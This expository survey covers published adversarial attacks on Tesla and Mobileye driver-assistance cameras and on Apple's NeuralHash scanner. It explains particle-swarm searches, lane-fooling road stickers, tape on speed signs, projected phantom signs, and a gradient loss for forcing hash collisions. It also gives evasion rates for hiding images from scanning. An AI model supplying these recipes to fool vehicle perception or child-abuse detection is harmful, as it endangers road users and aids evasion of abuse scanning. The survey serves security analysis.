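Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested adversarial attacks on cars and devices that were already on sale, mainly Teslas and cameras from Mobileye, an Intel-owned company that supplies many carmakers. The methods ranged from an automated search on a Tesla's own computer to a strip of electrical tape, so the tests also give some idea of how much optimization adds to an attack on the road.

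### An automated search for rain

Automatic wipers traditionally use an optical sensor that detects raindrops by the change in reflected light. Tesla instead used a neural network that scores images from a wide-angle camera between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab tried to start the wipers of a Model S when the windscreen was dry.

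They already had root access to the car's Autopilot computer, meaning full control over its software. This let them replace the camera image just before it reached the network and read the resulting score. They counted an attack as successful if the score reached a threshold such as 0.25.

Even with this access, the researchers couldn't easily compute a gradient, because Tesla had converted the network's calculations to 8-bit integers for efficiency and some layers were in a private compiled format. They therefore treated the network as a black box and tried several published attacks that need only its outputs.

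One of these was zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring the effect on the score. The basic version raises and then lowers each pixel's value separately. The car's camera images are 1280 by 960 pixels, so a single estimate would take about 2.46 million queries. Each query took at least a second, because the researchers had to upload the image to the car and wait for the result. One estimate would therefore take more than 28 days, and an attack needs many of them. The published method has shortcuts, but Keen still found it too slow. Training a surrogate on the car's outputs was too slow for the same reason.

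The team then turned to particle swarm optimization, which doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It starts with a group of random candidates, called particles, and scores each one. Every particle remembers the best position it has tried so far, and all of them know the best position that any particle has found. Each particle then moves by an amount that combines its previous movement with a pull towards both of these positions:

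$$v_{t+1} = w\,v_t + c_1r_1(p - x_t) + c_2r_2(g - x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the particle's current position, $v_t$ is its last movement, $p$ is the best position it has found, and $g$ is the best position the swarm has found. The constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly $v_t$, $p$ and $g$, respectively, affect the next movement, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that keep the particles from moving in the same way.

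Suppose the researchers wanted the best length for a line on the road, and one particle stands at 100 cm after moving up by 10 cm. Its own best length is 90 cm and the swarm's best is 60 cm. With $w = 0.3$, both other constants at 1 and both random numbers at 0.5, the next movement is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (90 - 100) + 0.5 \times (60 - 100) = -22$$

The particle therefore tries 78 cm next. If that scores better than 90 cm did, it becomes the particle's new best.

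For the wipers, each particle was a noise pattern with one value per pixel, and the researchers kept every value below 1,000 on a 16-bit scale. They used 50 particles, so a round of scoring took at least 50 seconds. One run raised the rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although the altered picture looked almost the same as the original. When the researchers fed the altered picture to the car with the automatic wiper setting on, the wipers started moving very fast.

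### A picture on a television

An attacker beside the road can't control every pixel in a car's camera image, so the researchers first tried confining the noise to a patch. The score fell but stayed above the threshold, and they couldn't reproduce the patch's shape and brightness in front of a real camera.

They solved this by including the camera in the search. They showed a picture on a television in front of the car, let the camera capture it, and used the resulting score to choose the next picture. Scattered black and white dots barely raised the score, probably because the camera couldn't resolve them. Worley noise, which graphics artists use to imitate textures such as stone and water, worked much better. Showing it on the television had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

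Keen's researchers guessed that the network responds mainly to texture. If so, the picture may have worked partly because it looked like water, and a photograph of raindrops might have worked as well. They don't report trying one, so the television test is weaker evidence that the optimization mattered than the digital test, in which the picture barely changed.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies on its website. Tesla objected that the wiper test, with a television placed directly in front of the windscreen, wasn't a situation drivers would face or a safety issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that customers could use the manual one. Keen had suggested that an attacker could use a roadside display or the advertising screens in the rear windows of Chinese taxis, but it didn't report testing either. Tesla was probably right that drivers wouldn't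 face such an attack, since few people would bother to turn on another driver's wipers.

### A lane one centimetre wide

Keen also tested attacks on steering, where errors are more serious. It first tried to hide a real lane line from the Model S, but succeeded only with patches around the line that it considered too conspicuous to use. Keen thought this was because Tesla had trained the network on many worn and partly covered lines. The researchers then tried to create a false lane line by putting small stickers on the ground at an intersection. In its self-steering mode, the car followed the stickers as if they continued its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

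The two results are probably connected. A detector that can find a badly worn line needs little evidence to report a lane, so false markings fool it more easily. Jing, Tang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to this oversensitivity in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a fuller account presented at USENIX Security in 2021.

Jing and colleagues wanted a marking that the car would accept as a lane and a driver would overlook. They scored each candidate by dividing the strength of the fake lane by the visibility of the marking:

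$$S = \frac{\sum_{\text{lane}} G_p}{\sum_{\text{marking}} \Delta G}$$

$G_p$ is the brightness of a pixel in the lane image that the network produces, where brighter means more confident. $\Delta G$ is how much the marking brightens each pixel it covers in the camera image. Halving a strip's width roughly halves the denominator, so it improves the score as long as the fake lane keeps more than half its strength.

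The researchers searched over eight numbers describing a marking, such as its length, width, brightness and distance from the car, rather than over individual pixels. They used a geometric model of the camera to calculate where the marking would appear in the picture. A person could therefore stick any marking the search produced onto a road. The researchers fixed the number of strips and their angle in advance and let the algorithm choose the rest.

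Particle swarm optimization found higher scores than the other four search methods tested. Across five camera images, the best markings were 1 to 5 cm wide and 59 to 133 cm long. They needed to be only slightly brighter than the ground, by 7 to 28 steps out of 255.

The paper also includes a rare comparison between the swarm algorithm and a search that a patient person could do without it. This search started with a strip 20 cm wide and 3 m long, reduced the width until the score was best, did the same for the length, and then adjusted the distance. It took 1,262 calculations of the lane picture and reached a score of 369.09, whereas the swarm took 87 and reached 449.70.

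Jing and colleagues conclude that their swarm method is about 15 times faster than the slow search, but the slow search tested every centimetre of length and distance. With 10 cm steps, it would have needed about 137 calculations and probably come close to the same result, because the best length (52 cm) and distance (1,290 cm) were at or near multiples of 10. The slow search reached 82% of the swarm's score, so optimization helped, but a simpler method would also have found a usable marking in this case.

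On the road, the researchers couldn't control a strip's brightness exactly, so they used white stickers, which stand out more than the faint lines the search had chosen. The car still detected a lane from a single strip 1.5 m long and 1 cm wide, in bright and dark conditions. Angled strips worked less well. The researchers considered the sticker very hard to notice, but they measured visibility by brightness and area and didn't report a test with drivers.

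In the final test, the researchers placed fake lane markings at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop, and let the car steer itself across at a little over 40 km/h. The car followed them 5.1 metres to the side and continued in the oncoming lane.

They argue that a driver couldn't have prevented this, because moving 5.1 metres took 0.918 seconds and people need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. The 0.918 seconds can't be right for a car that starts out going straight ahead. Covering that distance sideways in that time takes an acceleration of at least

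$$a = \frac{2 \times 5.1}{0.918^2} \approx 12.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

This is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver must have had more time than the paper suggests. A driver looking at a phone could still have reacted too late.

Tesla dismissed the 2019 version as "not a real-world concern", saying that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. When Jing and colleagues sent the company their later results, it confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

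### Which steps needed the car's computer

As Tencent Keen Security Lab stresses, the attacks on the wipers and the lane detection do not require root access to the victim's car. However, the researchers needed root access to their own car to develop the picture and stickers used in the attacks.

| Experiment | Needed to develop it | Needed to use it on another car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the digital picture | Control of the Autopilot computer | Control of the target's computer |
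| Picture on a television | Rain scores from the Autopilot computer | A screen in the camera's view |
| Strips on the road | Control of the Autopilot computer | Stickers |
| Steering with a gamepad | Control of the Autopilot computer | Control of the target's computer |

In the gamepad experiment, the researchers took over the steering by sending false commands from the Autopilot computer. They used ordinary hacking and didn't deceive a model, so the experiment doesn't count here as an attack on machine learning.

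Jing and colleagues assume that the attacker owns a car with the same lane detection as the victim's. This is reasonable, since anyone can buy one, and it removes the usual doubt about whether an attack will transfer, because the attacker practises on an exact copy. Gaining root access to the car is harder. Keen published the script it had used to do this, but Tesla had fixed the flaw it exploited in its 2018.24 software. Anyone repeating the search on a newer version would have needed another way in, and each query would have taken at least a second, which limits how much such a search can try.

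### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of research on the EyeQ3, a Mobileye camera system that read speed limit signs in older Teslas. The antivirus company's researchers had no access to the system's internals, so they built a surrogate from a webcam and their own sign classifier, and developed stickers that fooled the surrogate.

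The researchers first reproduced published attacks on stop signs, and got their classifier to mistake one for an "Added Lane" sign. Since cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs by themselves, they moved on to speed limit signs, where one pattern of stickers made the classifier read 35 mph as 45. The same pattern also fooled three well-known image networks. Stickers in random positions didn't fool the classifier, which showed that the pattern mattered and not just the damage to the sign.

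The researchers then put stickers on a 35 mph sign and tested it with two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Almost immediately, the cars' Mobileye cameras reliably misread the sign as 85 mph. To find out how many stickers were necessary, the team removed them one at a time, from four down to a single piece of black electrical tape. The camera still read 85 with only this two-inch or so piece extending the middle bar of the 3.

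The attack transferred from the surrogate to the product, but the tape makes the transfer less impressive. Only several stickers in particular places could fool the webcam classifier, while a much cruder change, the tape, fooled the commercial camera. Someone with no surrogate who wanted to make a 3 look like an 8 might well have started with tape. McAfee probably designed the stickers with a gradient attack on the surrogate, since it was following published methods of that kind, but it found the tape by trial and error.

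*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) is better evidence that optimized signs can fool a commercial system. The researchers had no knowledge of the car's machine learning model, and they altered speed limit signs in ways that people would be less likely to notice. They report that the printed signs consistently fooled the car's camera in real driving.

The misread sign could make a Tesla speed up because one feature set the cruise control to the detected speed limit. McAfee's researchers learned of the feature from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes. In their test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph after the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever. Stumpf (2020) reports in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the test ended at 50 mph. He also points out that the cruise control still responds to the car in front, so the tape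 couldn't make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a person. In CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, a spokesperson added that the company had designed this system to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other sources, such as maps. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, received the same answer from Mobileye but no answer from Tesla.

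The comparison with human drivers is only partly convincing. A driver could misread the number at a glance, but would be unlikely to believe that an ordinary street had an 85 mph limit. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration, though it doesn't describe a proper test. Mobileye's point about maps is stronger, because a system that knows the road's usual limit can reject an absurd reading without a better image model. Evtimov and colleagues recommend this kind of defence.

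McAfee told both companies about the problem in the autumn of 2019. They were grateful but announced no plans to change the existing cameras. Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable combination. Other carmakers also used the EyeQ3, but nobody seems to have tested their cars with the tape.

Mobileye said that newer versions handled such cases, and the tape did not fool a 2020 car with the latest camera. This is good evidence that the same tape no longer worked the same way, but McAfee describes the test as very limited, so it doesn't show that the newer camera resisted altered signs in general. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and apparently didn't read speed limit signs.

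### Signs made of light

An attacker can also show the camera a false sign without altering the real ones. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers attached a portable projector to a drone and projected a speed limit sign while a Renault drove through a city. The car's Mobileye 630 PRO, a device that displays speed limits to the driver, reported a limit of 90 km/h where the real limit was 30.

The researchers also projected 21 speed limits they considered incorrect, such as 43 and 200. The device ignored 15 of them but displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It seems to have matched some incorrect limits to the most similar signs it could recognize. Its check on the number was therefore only partly effective, and it had no effective check on whether the sign was a physical object.

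In a call described in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye's executives insisted that the experiment had revealed no vulnerability. They said the projected sign didn't count as spoofing because they reserved that word for inputs that a person wouldn't recognize as an attack. The reporter objected that no human driver would have accepted the sign. If a person can easily recognize the attack, that is a reason to expect more from the camera.

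*Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, extended the idea to Teslas (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system). A phantom, in the paper's terms, is a picture without depth that a car treats as a real object. In one test on a closed road, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X. The car braked from 18 mph to 14 mph, even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could detect nothing there.

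A driver might see a projected pedestrian, so the team measured how briefly an image could appear and still fool the system. They showed a Tesla stop signs lasting from one to 24 frames of video, at 24 frames a second. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article republished by Ben-Gurion University, an image reliably fooled the Tesla if it lasted 0.42 seconds (ten frames). An eighth of a second (three frames) was enough for the Mobileye device. In the Tesla tests, the screen was only two metres from the car, so a sign further away might need to stay visible for longer.

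For the final experiment, reported in *Attacking Tesla Model X’s Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues took a McDonald's commercial from YouTube, put a stop sign in the upper left corner for half a second, and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The television stood in for an internet-connected billboard, which the team didn't want to hack.

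The researchers used an algorithm to place the sign where people would be least likely to notice it in the advert, but they did not optimize the image against the car's model. They used an ordinary picture of a stop sign and needed no scores, gradients or surrogate model. The attack is best described as an informed trick, because the researchers had measured how long the image had to last.

Tesla replied to the researchers that Autopilot is meant only for an attentive driver with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that many people don't use it that way. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla gave Wired a comment.

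Charlie Miller, who worked on security at the self-driving car company Cruise, thought the attack would fail against most truly autonomous cars because they also measure distances with lasers. Ben Nassi replied that a car which ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents. Such a car could easily reject a billboard image, but it could just as easily reject a real pedestrian whom one sensor has missed. Nassi's team instead proposed a purely visual check that uses several small models to examine an object's lighting, surface, depth and surroundings. In tests on seven sign detectors, which were research models and not a Tesla's, the check reduced the attack's success rate from between 81.2% and 99.7% to 0.01%.

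Jing and colleagues point out that projected phantoms work only in the dark and are easy for drivers to notice, whereas the strip in their lane attack also works in daylight. However, phantoms leave no physical evidence, and the billboard version removes much of the need for darkness. *bAdvertisement* (2022) later tried the same approach with a printed advert, which made a Mobileye 630 PRO report a traffic sign, so protecting only digital billboards from hackers would not be enough.

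### Whether sign attacks work on other cars

These experiments each tested one or two products, so their results may not generalize to other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They took published sticker attacks designed to hide a sign from recognition systems, computed the stickers on surrogate models, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs with four car models from leading brands in the United States.

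The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues had first repeated three of the attacks on the original research models and got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with the reported 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so poor replication doesn't explain the gap.

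However, the attacks that worked did so every time. The 6.67% would therefore be little comfort to the owner of an affected car, and it would not much discourage an attacker who had tested the stickers on the right model in advance. The figure is more useful for judging the chances of someone who computes a sticker at home and puts it on a street sign, hoping to fool whichever car comes past.

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that commercial systems store detected signs in memory. Once a car has detected a stop sign, it keeps the sign's type and position until it has passed the sign. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign whenever the camera might detect it, while a false sign needs to be detected only once.

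Suppose a camera gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time will rarely succeed overall, but a false sign that the camera accepts only 10% of the time usually will:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Real video frames resemble one another, so the chances aren't independent and the difference would normally be smaller, but it is still large in the tests Wang and colleagues re-examined. The reported success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less when the calculation included the car's memory, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

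Sign memory may explain why a stop sign shown for half a second could stop a Tesla, since a brief detection would have been enough if that car also remembered signs. Memory protects real signs from stickers but makes false signs more dangerous, so the low success rate of hiding attacks can't be applied to the phantoms. It can't be applied directly to McAfee's tape either, because the tape changed what the camera read and didn't hide the sign.

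The results support Eykholt and colleagues' argument that researchers should attack whole systems. The stickers often fooled a model that judged single pictures, but the product's memory, a fairly simple component, may have been enough to defeat them. Wang and colleagues tested cars on sale after 2021, so earlier cars may have been easier to fool. McAfee's comparison of the old and new Mobileye cameras also suggests this.

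### Malicious use on the road

No account of these attacks documents malicious use on a public road before 2022. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks of this kind had not yet occurred in the wild, and they thought this was because earlier methods exposed the attacker's identity. Tesla told Keen in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Keen's report. McAfee called its work "highly academic", and its head of threat research, Steve Povolny, told Beene that an attack was "quite improbable" until cars became truly autonomous.

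News reports can make the record look worse than it is, because readers could easily mistake research demonstrations for crimes. CBS News wrote that "hackers" had put stickers on a road to send a Tesla into the wrong lane, but this apparently referred to Keen's experiment. It also said that stickers on a stop sign had earlier fooled a self-driving car, but Wang and colleagues list no commercial test for that work.

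Attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because a strip of white tape looks like litter, a phantom disappears, and cars make similar mistakes without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* includes a picture of a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A driver whose car braked for no visible reason would have little reason to suspect a billboard, and Tesla could say only that it had seen no affected customers.

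Still, such attacks were probably rare or absent. Tape and a projector were cheap, and McAfee's results were public from February 2020, so neither cost nor lack of skill can have stopped people. But they had little to gain. The Shanghai fraudsters could sell false invoices once they had passed a face check, whereas making a stranger's car brake or speed up brings no money by itself. The Ben-Gurion researchers mention mischief, extortion and terrorism as possible motives, but an attacker with those motives could also remove a stop sign or throw something onto the road.

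## Hash collisions against Apple's NeuralHash

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a system to search private photos for child abuse images. People have stronger reasons to attack such a system than a driver-assistance camera, because some want to hide these images and others might want to frame an enemy. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the system's central component, NeuralHash, and produced images that fooled it. Apple never switched the system on, so it is doubtful that this counts as an attack on a deployed system.

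### What Apple planned

Apple wanted to find copies of images that child protection organizations had already identified, not to judge new ones. According to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*, Apple's software would compare each photo with a set of known images before uploading it to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, maintains the set. The comparison used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Facebook had used perceptual hashes to block re-edited copies of the Christchurch video.

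Apple (2021) describes the system in a security review. The phone carries an encrypted list of hashes that its owner can't read. It hashes each photo before uploading it to iCloud, compares the hash with the list, and attaches an encrypted voucher containing the result and a small copy of the photo. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only after an account has passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. The servers then check the small copies with a second perceptual hash, which runs only there, and Apple's reviewers look at the copies that match again. If the reviewers confirm that the images show child abuse, they disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

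The threshold was there to prevent false accusations. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's hashes and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and it wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to stay below one in a trillion. If errors are independent, an account with $N$ photos has $\lambda = N/10^6$ false matches on average, and the chance of at least 30 is

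$$P = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For a library of a million photos, this probability is about $10^{-33}$. It stays below one in a trillion up to about 5.7 million photos, which fits Apple's statement that it had allowed for a library larger than any real one.

However, the calculation doesn't allow for correlated errors within one person's library. If one photo happens to match, so may the 29 others that its owner took of the same scene a few seconds later. Human reviewers would probably have noticed such a mistake.

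### From a picture to 96 bits

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted a copy of NeuralHash from a Mac and describe how it works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). NeuralHash's first stage is a neural network with 1.8 million parameters that turns an image, resized to 360 by 360 pixels, into a list $z$ of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to produce similar lists for an image and an edited copy of it, and dissimilar lists for different images.

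The second stage turns the list into bits. The 128 numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Ninety-six planes divide this space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on:

$$y_i = b_i \cdot z, \qquad h_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $b_i$ is a fixed list of 128 numbers that sets the direction of plane $i$.

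A made-up, simplified version of NeuralHash has two numbers per picture and three dividing lines, with $y_1 = z_1$, $y_2 = z_2$ and $y_3 = z_1 - z_2$. A photo of a cat gives $z = (0.5, 0.2)$, so $y = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$ and the hash is 111. A compressed copy gives $z = (0.45, 0.22)$, which is on the same side of every line, so its hash is also 111. A photo of a dog gives $z = (-0.3, 0.4)$, so $y = (-0.3, 0.4, -0.7)$ and the hash is 010.

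If a picture's point lies very close to a plane, a tiny change to the picture can flip the corresponding bit of its hash. Two devices can even compute different hashes for the same picture because they round numbers differently.

### The model gets out

NeuralHash was already on people's phones when Apple announced its plan. A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it hidden in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software, and rebuilt it in Python. OSnews quotes an article in The Verge that says the code was published on Tuesday 17 August, while MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* reports that Ygvar announced the discovery the next morning.

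Cory Cornelius used Ygvar's work to make the first collision, a pair of different images with the same hash. Bruce Schneier was writing about it by midday on 18 August in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021). One image was a photo of a dog and the other was artificial, according to Roboflow's *Apple's CSAM NeuralHash Collision*, so Cornelius had apparently matched the hash of a real picture from the start. The artificial images improved considerably within a day. A demonstration website later showed photos of kittens that someone had altered to match the hash of a dog picture.

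### How gradient descent produces a collision

The finished hash gives an attacker little guidance, since each bit is either right or wrong. But an attacker who has the model can read the values $y_i$ before they become bits, and these show how far the picture is from the correct side of each plane. Struppek and colleagues combined them into a loss:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\max\{0,\; d - t_i\,y_i(x)\}$$

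Here $x$ is the picture, and $t_i$ is 1 if the target hash has a 1 in position $i$ and −1 if it has a 0. With the margin $d$ set to zero, a correct bit adds nothing to the loss, and a wrong bit adds the picture's distance from that bit's plane. The attacker lowers the loss with repeated small gradient steps until all 96 bits match. A larger margin pushes the picture further past each plane, which should help the hashes still match despite small rounding differences between devices.

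In the invented version, giving the cat the dog's hash of 010 means making $y_1$ and $y_3$ negative. The loss starts at $(0.5 + 0 + 0.3)/3 \approx 0.27$. When the cat's point reaches $(-0.01, 0.2)$, $y$ is $(-0.01, 0.2, -0.21)$ and the loss is zero. The cat's point is still far from the dog's, but the hashes match because both points are on the same side of each line. This helps explain why two pictures can have the same hash without looking alike.

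Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 dog photos as a substitute for the secret list and tried to make 10,000 other images match it. They added a loss term to discourage visible changes. The attack succeeded for 90.81% of the images, after 1,190 steps on average. Most of the altered images had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

For each image, the researchers targeted the dog picture whose hash was already closest. An attacker who knew only a few hashes from the real list would have fewer targets to choose from, and might succeed less often or have to change the images more.

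### Hiding an image

Evasion is easier than forcing a match, because any different hash will do. In the same experiments, a gradient attack changed the hash of all 10,000 images, usually in about five steps. An attack limited to changes along edges in the picture succeeded on 99.95% of the images, and one that changed as few pixels as possible succeeded on 98.21%, changing an average of 21.5 pixels.

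The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed at least one bit of an image's hash, which would hide the image only if Apple required an exact match. Published descriptions of Apple's plan disagree about whether it did. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because the researchers could also change more than half of the hash bits for every image while keeping the picture very similar to the original.

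Ordinary editing also changed the hashes. Across 1.28 million images, rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5% of the bits on average, and mirroring it changed 29%. Moderate compression changed only about 2%. Struppek and colleagues didn't give success rates for these edits, but they concluded that mirroring would evade detection in most cases. Apple had designed NeuralHash to recognize a picture after resizing or cropping, and Schneier mentioned early tests in which it tolerated resizing but not cropping.

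Someone hiding images therefore had little need for gradient-based attacks. Eric Rescorla pointed out in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, on Educated Guesswork, that Apple would scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so a user could avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos. He concluded that the design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it.

### What it would have taken to frame someone

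Simple tricks were almost useless for framing an innocent person, unlike for most other goals in these cases. An unrelated photo has a negligible chance of matching a particular hash, so an attacker would need an automated search, which would be easier than the rest of the attack.

The attacker would first need hashes from Apple's list, which was secret. Rescorla expected some to leak anyway, because anyone with NeuralHash and a known abuse image can compute the image's hash. The attacker would then have to make more than 30 matching images, get the victim to store them in iCloud, and get them past the second hash and the reviewers.

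Apple relied on these later steps in answering reports of the collision. It told the news site Motherboard that Ygvar had extracted a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that if this version had collisions, he expected the final one to have them too. He was probably right, since a new network of the same type would still have gradients. MacRumors quotes the researcher Nicholas Weaver, who thought all an attacker could do was "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out.

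In Schneier on Security's *More on Apple’s iPhone Backdoor* (2021), Schneier doubted that the second hash had been part of Apple's original design, because it wasn't in the original specification. But Apple described it in the security review, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates to 13 August, before Cornelius's collision. Apple may have added the second hash in response to earlier criticism, but not in response to that collision.

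How much Apple's second hash would have helped depends on whether images that fool NeuralHash also tend to fool the second hash. Rescorla couldn't tell, and suggested that Apple publish figures on the overlap. Roboflow, a computer vision company, ran the first colliding pair through CLIP, an OpenAI network that relates pictures to words. CLIP linked the real image to words about dogs and the artificial one to words such as "generated". So a second network can catch a collision made for the first, but nobody had tried to make that image fool CLIP. Apple's second hash would have been harder to attack than NeuralHash, because an outsider could neither compute its gradient nor see its results.

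Struppek and colleagues worried more that a government controlling the hash list could alter protest pictures to match it, spread them on social media, and identify the people who saved them. Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two organizations under different governments, and said its reviewers would report only child abuse images. These safeguards would have made such surveillance much harder, but they depended on Apple's ability to resist pressure, which tests of NeuralHash could not measure.

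### Collisions that nobody made

Two unaltered pictures can also have the same hash by chance. Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of Roboflow, looked for such natural collisions among 1,431,168 images from ImageNet, a public research collection. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), he reports 595 matches between files that weren't exact duplicates. Almost all were resized, cropped or watermarked copies that NeuralHash had correctly matched. Two were false matches, which paired a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a worm.

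Dwyer gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but he had squared the number of images, which counts every pair twice. The number of distinct pairs is

$$\frac{1{,}431{,}168 \times 1{,}431{,}167}{2} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{12}$$

If NeuralHash gave each image a uniformly random 96-bit code, the expected number of collisions would be

$$\frac{1.02 \times 10^{12}}{2^{96}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-17}$$

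Two collisions are far more than a random code of NeuralHash's length would be expected to produce, but a perceptual hash can't behave like a random code because it has to give similar pictures similar hashes. Both colliding pairs showed objects on plain backgrounds. The observed rate, one false match in about 512 billion pairs, is what a random 39-bit code would produce, although two collisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

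Dwyer thought his result was plausibly similar to Apple's, but he didn't know how many hashes were on NCMEC's list. At his rate, corrected for the double counting, Apple's three false matches among 100 million photos would imply a list of about 15,000 hashes. If the list had a million hashes, Apple should have found about 195 false matches. Finding only three would mean that ImageNet pictures collide with one another much more often than ordinary photos collide with pictures on the list.

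### Faces and PhotoDNA

Natural collisions are much more common among faces. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities and found 12 false matches, about 300 times Dwyer's rate per pair. They found none in a set of pictures without people, which is consistent with Dwyer's result because, at his rate, a set of the same size would produce only about 0.04 matches.

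The likely reason is that faces fall on the same side of many of the planes. In pictures without people, each bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were outside that range, and many bits tended to change together. Heavy blurring made the faces even more alike and raised the number of false matches to 270.

The paper claims to be the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but it doesn't discuss or cite Dwyer's finding. Dwyer's two pairs meet the paper's own definition of a natural collision, which requires only that nobody has altered the inputs to make their hashes equal, so the claim seems to be an oversight. The paper does appear to be the first to show how much worse the problem is for faces.

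Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. More than 150 organizations use it to find child abuse images. It contains no neural network, and it treats two images as a match if the distance between their 1,152-bit hashes is below a threshold. Microsoft hasn't published the threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used two values that earlier research had recommended.

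| Test | Images | False matches | Pairs per false match | Random code with the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, ImageNet | 1,431,168 | 2 | 512 billion | 39 bits |
| NeuralHash, faces | 202,599 | 12 | 1.7 billion | 31 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 150 | 202,599 | 1 | 20.5 billion | 34 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 175 | 202,599 | 32 | 641 million | 29 bits |

At the looser threshold, PhotoDNA produced more false matches than NeuralHash, so natural collisions aren't unique to neural networks. But PhotoDNA was better at recognizing copies. The face collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. NeuralHash missed about two-thirds of them, while PhotoDNA missed 24.1% at the stricter threshold and 17.8% at the looser one. The comparison is a little unfair to NeuralHash because the researchers required its hashes to be identical.

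The paper estimates that among 100 million faces, about 5.5% would share a NeuralHash with a different picture. That figure doesn't apply to Apple's system, which was planned to compare photos with a fixed list and not with one another. If the list held 100,000 portraits, the observed rate would give a false match for about one portrait in 17,000. This is nearly 60 times the rate of one in a million that Apple cautiously assumed, and about 2,000 times the rate in Apple's test on real photos.

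The celebrity photos probably explain much of this gap, since they are mostly frontal portraits and resemble one another more than the pictures in an ordinary library do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the collection is narrow, and they had no access to real abuse material. Their results give good reason to doubt Apple's error rate for people who store many portraits, but do not allow a reliable estimate of how many users Apple would have wrongly flagged.

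PhotoDNA's advertised error rate of one in 50 billion is similarly ambiguous. The paper says the real rate is many orders of magnitude higher, and traces the advertised figure to 2019 testimony in which Farid didn't explain how he got it. If the figure is per image, the real rate is far higher, but if it is per pair of images, the single false match in 20.5 billion pairs at the stricter threshold is hardly evidence against it.

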